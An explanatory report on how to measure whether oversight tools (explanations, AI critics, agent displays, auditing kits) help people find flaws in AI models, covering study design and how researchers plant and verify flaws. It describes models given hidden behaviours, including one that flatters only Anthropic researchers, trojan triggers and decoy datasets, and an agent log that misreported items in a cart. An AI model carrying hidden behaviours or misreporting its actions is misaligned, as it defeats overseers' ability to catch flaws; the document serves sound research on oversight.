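# How to measure whether oversight tools help people find flaws in AI models

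## What does it mean for a tool to improve detection?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity, sometimes supported by technology, that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

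An oversight tool is anything a person receives to help them find flaws in an AI model or its output. To test whether it helps, researchers compare what people find with the tool to what comparable people find without it. The difference in detection is the tool's uplift. Such tests are expensive, which is also a problem for regulators. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments on people, which take far more resources.

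### Four kinds of oversight tool

An explanation tool shows what a model's decision appears to rest on. A familiar example is a heat map that colours the regions of an image that seem to have mattered most to the decision. For tables of data, such as loan applications, the methods LIME and SHAP give each input a score for its share in the result. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on human participants and found that feature-by-feature explanations like these were the most common.

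An AI critic is a model that points out possible errors in another model's output for a human reviewer. CriticGPT, an older OpenAI critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), read a question and the code a chatbot had written in answer, then attached comments to particular lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) calls that earlier work unsuitable for practical deployment and describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code base and run the code before commenting. By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

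An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by operating a web browser. Some oversight tools display its actions to the person supervising it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied one such display, Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser.

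An auditing kit is a set of tools for examining a whole model for unwanted tendencies. Anthropic released one, Petri, in October 2025. Researchers write short instructions describing the situations they want to test. An auditor model plays these out in conversation with the target model, a judge model scores the transcripts, and people review the most worrying ones. Petri is now in its third version, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs has run its development since May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

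### Flaws in a model and flaws in an output

Suppose a hospital buys a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of the pneumonia images in its training data came from one ward, whose machine prints a small letter in the corner, and the model has learned to look for the letter. The letter is a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The model is usually right on images from that ward, and its flaw may not be visible in any single answer.

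A flaw in a single output is different from a flaw in the model. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder named "/safedir". The chatbot's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder named "/safedir_private". CriticGPT pointed out the error and suggested a stricter comparison. Someone who reads the code closely enough can find this bug without any other information.

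Reading outputs closely may not be enough when the flaw is in the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. One of them gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so a reviewer could read its ordinary conversations for days without seeing the flaw.

A reviewer of outputs decides whether to accept a piece of work, while an auditor decides whether a model is fit for use. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, and systemic oversight, such as a designer watching a system over many cases and eventually retraining it. A tool may be good for one of these jobs and useless for the other, so anyone who claims that a tool "finds flaws" needs to specify which kind.

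### From evidence to verdict

A tool improves detection only if its output contains evidence of the flaw, the person notices and understands that evidence, and the person then reaches the right verdict. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as a search for signals, in which relevant information must be available and overseers must detect it and interpret it correctly.

In the X-ray example, each link can fail on its own. A reviewer might have a heat map and need to decide whether the hospital should use the model.

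- The evidence is missing. The heat map method is crude and colours the lungs, although the model is using the letter. The reviewer studies the map with care, understands what it shows and draws the conclusion that it supports. The model passes.
- The evidence is there, but the reviewer does not take it in. The corner glows red while the reviewer, who is used to reading X-rays, looks only at the lungs. Or the reviewer sees the red patch and puts it down to noise. Anyone who had understood the patch would have rejected the model.
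- The reviewer understands the evidence and still decides wrongly. They see that the model is reading the letter, recall that it scored 95 percent on the hospital's test images, and approve it.

All of these breaks happen in practice. In the Magentic-UI research, one participant ordering a pizza added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Another participant noticed an error in a list of recipes but judged it acceptable. The understanding link can fail for AI investigators too. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent summaries of conversations with a model whose hidden behaviour was to grow more peppy as a chat went on. The summaries explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent misread it as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

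It is hard to say whether accepting the list in the recipe case was a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their participants' idea of a correct result was subjective and shifted during the task. Without a standard fixed in advance, nobody can tell whether someone missed a flaw or tolerated it. This is one reason researchers use planted flaws, which are defects they put into a model or an output on purpose.

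A person can also reach the right verdict without help from the tool, by luck or from their own knowledge. A radiologist who has been fooled by corner markings before may check for them regardless of what the heat map shows. So a correct verdict from someone who had the tool is only weak evidence that the tool helped.

### Trust, satisfaction, understanding and accuracy

Many evaluations of oversight tools measure something other than detection. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) attribute this partly to a division between academic fields, in which machine learning researchers tend to evaluate explanations by computation while researchers in human-computer interaction look at users' trust and understanding. In a table of studies sorted by what they measured, Rong and colleagues list 31 under trust and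 15 under the detection of undesired behaviour. At least six of those 15 asked participants to rate how fair a model seemed, which is different from measuring whether they detected its flaws.

Trust is the outcome most likely to mislead, because a tool that helps people find flaws should lower their trust in a flawed model. Some researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and others measure how often people agree with the model. Frequent agreement is good only when the model's decisions are correct, and is otherwise overtrust. A tool that raises trust whether or not the model is right will make people accept more bad outputs along with the good ones.

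User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people found flaws. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80 percent of reactions to their code review tool's comments were positive and that engineers changed their code after 52.7 percent of comments. These figures suggest that engineers found the comments useful, but they don't measure how many of the same bugs the engineers would have caught unaided or how many bugs both the engineers and the tool missed.

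People can feel that they understand a model when they don't, and Rong and colleagues note that perceived and actual understanding often differ. Actual understanding is closer to detection because it comes in the middle of the chain, but it doesn't include a judgement about whether something is wrong. For example, *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a display of agent actions by timing eight people as they answered questions about what an agent had done. Someone could answer all such questions correctly and still not realise that the agent had bought tickets for the wrong day.

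Technical accuracy comes at the start of the chain. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) distinguishes explanations that accurately reflect the model from explanations that are useful to people, and a tool's explanations can have either property without the other. For example, a perfectly accurate account of a large model might contain millions of numbers, too many for a reviewer to read.

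If a tool fails to improve detection, data on accuracy and understanding can help identify which step failed. But these data cannot establish whether a tool improves detection. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

### Comparing people with and without the tool

Suppose a company offers an AI critic to its code reviewers, and those who choose to use it find more bugs than those who don't. The critic may have helped, or the keener reviewers may have been the ones who chose it. Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the tool, so that skill and patience differ between the groups only by luck, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The control group, which works without the tool, judges the same kind of items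 under the same conditions, using either their ordinary methods or a placebo tool that looks like the real one but gives no useful information about the item.

In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition. Some people are much better than others at finding flaws, so this design needs fairly large groups to distinguish the effect of a condition from differences in skill. In a within-subjects design, every participant works under all conditions. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the variation in skill, so this design needs fewer participants, and researchers often choose it when they need scarce experts such as radiologists. Of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, slightly more than 55 percent used a between-subjects design, about 30 percent used a within-subjects design, and the remaining 15 percent or so mixed the two.

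When the same people work both with and without a tool, one condition can affect the other. Participants improve with practice or get tired, and they can't search afresh for a bug they have already found. Researchers therefore counterbalance by having some participants start with the tool and others without it, and by swapping the items between conditions. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge four answers with a copy of the original Magentic-UI display and four different answers with a new display, in varying order. Two answers in each set of four were wrong.

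The correct answers in those sets are clean items, that is, items without a flaw, and they are there for a reason. A participant who flags everything will catch every flaw. Only clean items reveal that this person is not telling good from bad. Every judgment falls into one of four cells:

| | Participant flags the item | Participant does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed item** | Hit | Miss |
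| **Clean item** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of flawed items, and the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean items. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of the two rates changed. In the experiment just described, accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent with the new display. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from false alarms falling from two to none.

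When hits and false alarms both rise, the tool may only have made people more willing to flag items. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person tells flawed items from clean ones, from the criterion (c), which is how much evidence a person needs before flagging an item.

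An AI critic's hits and false alarms are easy to confuse with those of the person using it. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic's invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise avoid. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their critic miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They value a comment as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. This is a sensible way to tune a critic, but measuring how much the critic improves detection still requires counting what the people using it flag and what they miss.

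### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use. The scheme also fits other oversight tools.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool by having real users do real tasks with it. For example, doctors would make diagnoses using an explanation tool designed for diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened or partial version of the task, as long as domain experts do it, and they list "better identification of errors" among the results to measure. They also recommend comparing the tool's benefit with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task, which is a demanding baseline.

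Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, often so that laypeople can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from its input and an explanation (which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once such experiments have validated the kind of model being evaluated, and also for immature methods or where experiments on people would be unethical.

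A study of human detection can be application-grounded or human-grounded, the two levels that involve people. It would be application-grounded if professional code reviewers looked for bugs in the kind of code they normally review, and human-grounded if laypeople looked for an obvious defect in a toy image classifier. Forward simulation is also human-grounded, but it is not a detection task, because participants predict the model's output whether or not that output is right. AuditBench has no human participants, so it is functionally grounded, even though its AI investigator does much the same job as a human auditor and is a far closer stand-in for one than a count of features.

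Many studies fall between levels. In the CriticGPT research, the conditions were close to real work, because the reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT and could run the code and consult manuals. But contractors had inserted many of the bugs on purpose. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that fully application-grounded evaluation is rare in its field because it is slow and the results apply to only one application. Most evidence about tools therefore comes from simplified tasks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list an open problem about these tasks, which is to determine what features of the real task they have to keep.

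## Why do so many tool papers rely on case studies?

Most papers that introduce an explanation tool include no experiment with people. Many instead offer a case study, in which someone, often the tool's author, finds something with the tool and nobody attempts the same task without it.

### How many papers test with people?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade, of which only 253 had terms for human testing in their title or abstract. They reviewed those 253 and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the rest, 128 included some test of their method on people, which is 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

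The true share is almost certainly higher. To get into the group of 253, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Neither "study" nor "participant" was on the list, so the search missed any abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants". The search also excluded everything after the abstract, and nobody checked the other 18,001 papers by hand. Rong and colleagues searched for "user study" and "participant" and found 97 papers from just nine conferences over five years, which makes it hard to believe that the whole field produced only 128 in a decade. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such searches are imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 percent.

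Reviewers who read the papers themselves get higher figures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three had only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. User studies appeared in 22 percent of the papers, and 23 percent of those studies involved domain experts, or roughly 16 papers out of 312. The share of papers with only anecdotes fell over the period because more authors computed quality scores, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent.

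A newer count covers 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had an AI model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 percent included a user study. The team checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent, so these percentages are approximate. They also don't show that user studies have become rarer since 2020, because Nauta and colleagues covered different conferences and did their own coding. A reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in five explainability papers at the big machine learning conferences include a user study.

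Far fewer papers measure whether people find flaws. Suh and colleagues report that many of the studies they reviewed only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't state how many people took part.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME. The paper's test with wolves and huskies shows how a persuasive demonstration can leave the main question unanswered. To explain a decision about an image, LIME hides random parts of the image, records how the classifier's answer changes, and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each part contributed. It then displays the parts that contributed most.

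The team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf was in a snowy scene and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The logic of the test still holds, although the classifier is long obsolete.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.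 Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, and people who had not built the tool found the flaw, which makes this a better test than most case studies. But naming the flaw did not always lead students to distrust the classifier. By the end, only two students failed to name the snow, yet three still trusted the classifier, so at least one of those three had named it.

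The study had no control group, however, and the students always saw the explanations on their second look at the photographs. By then they had already thought about how the classifier might work, and both of its mistakes pointed to snow. Twelve had named snow on the first look, without help. A control group could have looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations. If 20 out of 27 people in that group had named snow on the second look, the explanations would account for about five of the 13 additional students, and the second look for the rest.

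The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because every student judged the same bad classifier. LIME's picture of a few image fragments on a grey background might make people suspicious of even a good classifier. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include a sound classifier as a clean item. A placebo tool that displayed random fragments would also have helped.

The flaw suited the tool, because LIME works by showing and hiding parts of a picture, and snow fills a definite part. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. If the flaw had involved something like that tint, the same 27 students might have learned nothing from the explanations.

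A larger experiment in the same paper has a related gap, because every version of it gave people explanations. Crowd workers chose between two text classifiers, one of which relied on features that would not carry over to new data. Ribeiro and colleagues ran each version with 100 people, and most picked the better classifier. People did better with explanations from LIME than with those from a simpler method, but the results don't show how they would have done with only the texts and the classifiers' answers.

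### Why authors stop at case studies

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a test, and for real flaws they often don't. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Spanish grammar requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't supply one, so the translation is valid. The model may have used the masculine because it associates doctors with men, or because the masculine is the default in Spanish. Nobody can tell which from the sentence, so a researcher whose tool points to bias can present the example as a case study but can't score the tool on it. Nauta and colleagues also point out, citing earlier work, that when an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation tool, and studying the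 explanation more closely doesn't show which. Planted flaws avoid much of these problems, but researchers have to do extra work to build the flawed model and prove that the flaw is there.

Experts are scarce and their time is expensive. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study at Feedzai, a financial start-up, in which fraud analysts had to take time out of their daily work to judge transactions. The analysts did no better with explanations from LIME and two other popular tools than with the model's score alone. For a second project, on matching papers with peer reviewers, the researchers began with a simplified task and stand-in participants. The Feedzai result also suggests that authors may avoid such studies because they could spend months on one and learn that their tool doesn't help. A case study carries almost no such risk, since an author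 can look for another example if the first one fails.

Tools also change faster than researchers can test them. Nauta and colleagues cite the complaint that small changes to an explanation method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people. The auditing kit Petri is already in its third version, so a careful study of the first would describe a tool that its developers have since replaced. Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening tools first with a test that takes less work than a user study. They train a model on exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and check how well it predicts the right answer. If it predicts badly, the display probably lacks the information people would need. They don't regard this as a substitute for a user study, because the model isn't meant to imitate how people decide.

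The evidence that reviewers reward new methods is more indirect. Moshkovitz and colleagues found seven times as many papers with new methods as papers with user studies, and they ask reviewers to start treating the design of an evaluation as a contribution. By contrast, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) complained in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* that reviewers at human-computer interaction conferences expected a usability evaluation in nearly every paper on a new design, and that almost all accepted papers had some kind of evaluation. Participants cost money in both fields, so cost alone can't explain the difference, and reviewers' expectations probably explain part of it.

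Users of these tools don't seem to press for better evidence either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular, while 29 percent cited rigorous research as a reason. Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

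Case studies are also easy to produce, because the author knows where to look. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that researchers can cherry-pick examples without meaning to, and compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own expectations in an inkblot. They describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which several heat map methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers had reset all of the model's parameters, destroying whatever it had learned. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image and has no access to the model. People naturally pay attention to outlines, so an author who expects the model to rely on a cat's ears may take a map with clear ears as confirmation, even if the map has nothing to do with the model.

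Finally, some authors believe their explanations are clear enough to need no test. Among the papers without human testing, Suh and colleagues found some that called their method explainable by design, and many that treated its explainability as obvious because its explanations were short or in ordinary language. Nauta and colleagues found the same argument made for models with a supposedly transparent structure, and note the standard reply that even a transparent model becomes unreadable once it is large enough. This is the weakest reason, because if an explanation really makes a flaw obvious, the effect on detection will be large, and a small, cheap study should be enough to show it.

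### When a demonstration is enough

Greenberg and Buxton, who had spent decades running and teaching usability tests, make a reasonable case that testing a design on people too early can lead a team to drop a good idea. A new design is rough and incomplete. If researchers compare it with a mature rival, participants will run into its faults at once, while its possible benefits are much harder to measure. Early radio, for example, would have done poorly in a usability test even though it was worth pursuing. When Guglielmo Marconi transmitted three clicks of Morse code across the Atlantic in 1901, he needed balloons to lift the antenna. The sound was barely audible, and many scientists thought he had heard atmospheric noise.

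Greenberg and Buxton are just as critical of the user tests that do get published. They argue that researchers tend to set up a situation that favours the new technique, often without noticing, and then report that it did better. They call such a test an existence proof, because it shows only that the technique does better in at least one situation. They think good science requires risky tests that try to prove the claim wrong. The husky study tested participants, but that doesn't by itself make it strong evidence, because the researchers chose the flaw, the photographs and the two revealing mistakes.

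Their argument applies best to new ideas and gets weaker as a tool spreads. LIME may have been an early idea in 2016, but in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used methods of its general type. Once people rely on a tool to decide whether a model is fit for use, it is no longer too early to ask whether it helps them. Greenberg and Buxton accept case studies as one way to support a design, but they want authors to explain what they considered, what they learned and what problems they expect.

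A different defence applies to tools with many uses. In *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research*, Ledo, Houben and colleagues (2018) reviewed 68 papers on toolkits, meaning platforms that let people build new interactive systems. Sixty-six of the papers used demonstrations and 19 used nothing else, while 35 had outside people try the toolkit. Ledo and colleagues consider demonstrations a legitimate method, because an experiment can cover only a few of a toolkit's uses and researchers may pick tasks that suit it. A varied set of examples shows more of what the toolkit can do. They also recommend rebuilding things that already exist, to show that the toolkit can handle known problems.

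An auditing kit is like a toolkit in that researchers can use it to look for almost any unwanted tendency. The equivalent of rebuilding a known system would be to find flaws that other people have already documented, so that the results can be checked against them. But Ledo and colleagues point out that a demonstration may not show that anyone except the authors can use the toolkit, and that authors often don't discuss what works badly. They recommend matching the evaluation to the claim. By that rule, a few good examples can support the claim that a kit is flexible, but not the claim that auditors find more flaws with it.

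Some critics go further and argue that people are the wrong judges. Nauta and colleagues cite the objection that user studies favour simple explanations that match what users expect, and penalise methods that reflect the model more accurately. This is a good argument against asking participants which explanation they prefer, but a much weaker one against a detection test, which scores them on whether they find the flaw.

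### What to ask of a case study

A good case study shows that a tool can help people find a flaw. In addition to the husky example, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Nobody had planted this spurious correlation for the demonstration, and anyone with the data can confirm it by counting words. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realising that they would fail on other data.

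The example doesn't show how often LIME exposes such flaws, whether someone less skilled would have understood the highlighted words, or whether a simple list of the words most strongly tied to each class would have exposed the problem just as quickly. Answering these questions about uplift requires a comparison. A reader can still judge how much weight a case study deserves by asking a few questions about it.

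- **Who chose the case?** An author who picks an example after seeing the results will naturally pick a good one. A case that an outsider chose, or that the authors drew at random, says more about ordinary use.
- **Did the person using the tool already know the flaw?** Someone who knows that the classifier relies on snow will recognise snow in a vague heat map. Someone who doesn't may see noise.
- **How many attempts failed?** Suppose that a tool has only a 5 percent chance of exposing the flaw in any given model. An author who tries it on 20 models still has a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and a paper about that one success would look the same as a paper about a tool that works every time.
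- **Who used the tool?** Authors know its quirks and have had months of practice. A find by a newcomer is better evidence that other people could do the same.
- **What else would have found the flaw?** Reading a sample of outputs or counting words may take ten minutes. If nobody tried the cheap method, the tool may have added nothing.
- **Can anyone confirm the flaw without the tool?** Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, which means that some test could prove them wrong. For the religion classifier, one such test is to remove the header words, retrain the classifier and see whether its accuracy on the original posts drops. If the only evidence for a flaw is the tool's own display, the case study hasn't yet shown that there was anything to find.

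## How do researchers plant a flaw and prove that it is there?

Researchers plant a flaw so that they know what participants should find, but the planting can go wrong. A model trained on doctored data may not learn the intended flaw, and a supposedly clean model may have a flaw that nobody planned. After choosing a type of flaw and inserting it, researchers therefore check that the flawed version has it and the clean version doesn't. They then test the difficulty on a few people, and keep participants and staff from learning which version is which. Many of the best-documented examples involve image classifiers and language models that are now obsolete, but the same steps apply to newer models.

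### Choosing the flaw

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts flaws in a model by whether they come from the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), or the inputs it receives once it is in use.

| Source of the flaw | Example | Does it show in the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: spurious correlation | Every bird appears against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Not while new pictures follow the same pattern |
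| Training data: wrong labels | 10 percent of the training pictures have the wrong label | Somewhat: accuracy on new pictures is 88 percent, compared with 94 percent for a normal model |
| Parameters | Random numbers replace the learned ones, layer by layer | Yes |
| Inputs | A classifier for birds and dogs receives pictures of clothing | Yes |

The last column matters because a flaw that shows in the model's answers can't test an explanation tool. Anyone who sees a beagle labelled "pug" can tell without a heat map that something is wrong. In their study with 54 people, Adebayo and colleagues used classifiers for ten dog breeds and made some of the flaws more extreme than those in the table. They randomised all the training labels for one model and reset the last layer of another. Participants rejected these models mainly because the breed names were wrong, so the two models were poor tests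 of the heat maps. The model with the spurious correlation was a better test. Each breed had its own background, which was the same in the training and test pictures, so the breed names gave participants little sign of the flaw.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, also point out that developers can detect reset parameters just by monitoring the model's accuracy. They recommend planting flaws that make a model right for the wrong reasons, because ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal them.

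A planted flaw can also be too easy for the tool to expose, as the snow in the husky study was for LIME. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals: a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a striped pattern, and a slight background blur. The blur is much harder to notice than the other two, even for someone looking straight at it. A tool that exposes only the tag is still useful, but a study that planted only the tag would overstate how well the tool works.

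Choosing part of the flaw at random also helps. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, which are hidden rules that make a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. They picked the wrong answers at random from 1,000 classes, so a smiley emoji triggered the answer "bullfrog" and a fork triggered "cicada". They chose the triggers themselves, using a mix of pasted patches, changes in the style of the whole picture, and everyday objects.

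### Inserting it without leaving traces

Adebayo and colleagues made their bird and dog images by placing animals from existing photographs on new backgrounds. This is easy and gives exact control, but the images can look wrong. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier dataset built in a similar way because its artificial-looking pictures lead participants to suspect the background. Participants may then name the flaw without any help from the tool.

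The model can also learn to react to traces of the editing, such as sharp edges, so Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches. They designed some triggers to work on only one kind of picture. A strawberry was meant to make the model label a red wolf as a goose, but not to affect how it labeled other animals. For every wolf picture they edited, they also added a strawberry to a picture of something else and kept that picture's correct label. Without these extra pictures, the model might have learned that any strawberry means "goose", which is a different flaw from the one in the answer key.

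Text has the same problem. Idahl and colleagues discuss decoy datasets, training sets with a spurious correlation added on purpose. In one made from film reviews, the word "text" appears at a random place in every positive sentence and "video" in every negative one, as in "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Anyone who reads a few of these sentences will notice the pattern. They made a less obvious decoy by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie". The remaining reviews are unaltered, but "movie" now appears only in positive ones.

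The researchers describe a decoy by its coverage and its productivity. Coverage is the share of all training examples that contain the decoy. Productivity is the share of those examples that belong to their most common class. After the deletion, the productivity of "movie" is 1, because all the remaining examples that contain it are positive, while its coverage is below 3.3 percent. A decoy needs high productivity and enough coverage for the model to learn it, but it must also be natural enough that people don't notice it in the raw data.

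Casper and colleagues used a similar method for their everyday objects. They found photographs that already contained a fork and changed their labels to "cicada". Relabelling and deleting leave no marks on the individual items, so they are safer than editing where the data allow it.

Researchers often give a language model a hidden behaviour by finetuning it, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. This can leave traces inside the model that readers of its outputs would not see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 finetuned models. The researchers fed each one ordinary web text unrelated to its finetuning and compared its activations (the numbers it computes internally) with those of the original model. When they added the difference back into the finetuned model, it wrote text resembling its training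 data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes answered an unrelated request with something like a baking manual.

An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models. This is a serious problem for testing tools that read a model's internals, because such a tool may detect traces of the planting rather than the flaw itself. An auditor using the tool would then do better in the experiment than on a model that had learned the same behaviour in ordinary training. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

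### A generator built for the purpose

Some researchers use computer-drawn images instead of photographs. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a program that draws two imaginary animals, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. Researchers can separately set the colour of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's bend, rotation and position. Participants have no prior knowledge of these animals, whereas participants in an earlier study that used photographs of horses started reasoning about riding equipment.

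A model will learn a spurious correlation only if it improves the model's predictions, so the program makes the legs ambiguous in some pictures. In the version that Sixt and colleagues used, leg position runs from 0 to 1, and the two animals are equally common between 0.48 and 0.52, so the legs give no information there. In that range, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. In pictures where the legs are clear, colour is spread more evenly between the two animals. Colour therefore helps the model classify the ambiguous pictures, while a person looking through the pictures still sees plenty of blue Stretchies.

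Sixt and colleagues designed the material to be hard for some existing tools, rather than choosing a flaw to suit them. Colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting a region can't show which of them the model is using. The researchers correctly predicted that people using one such tool would do badly. This design limits the conclusions, because the same tool might do better with a flaw that has its own place in the picture.

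### Proving that the model has the flaw

A model trained on doctored data may not learn the intended flaw. The simplest check is to give the model the spurious feature by itself. Adebayo and colleagues showed their classifier pictures of skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, and 97 percent of the time it answered "bird" or "dog" according to the background.

Researchers can also test the model on data where the correlation doesn't hold. Idahl and colleagues tested the model trained on the "movie" decoy on all the original test sentences containing that word, both positive and negative. It was right 47.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Researchers have to focus on the affected sentences because an error in fewer than 3.3 percent of the data barely changes the overall accuracy.

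In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of check into a measure called the spurious score. Take a picture that doesn't contain the signal and that the model doesn't already place in the class associated with it. Add the signal. The score is the probability that the model now switches to that class. For a signal *s* and its class *j*,

score(*s*, *j*) = P[ *f*(*x* + *s*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ]

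where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for picture *x*, and *x* + *s* is the same picture with the signal added. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as flawed if it scores above 0.85 for any of the planted signals.

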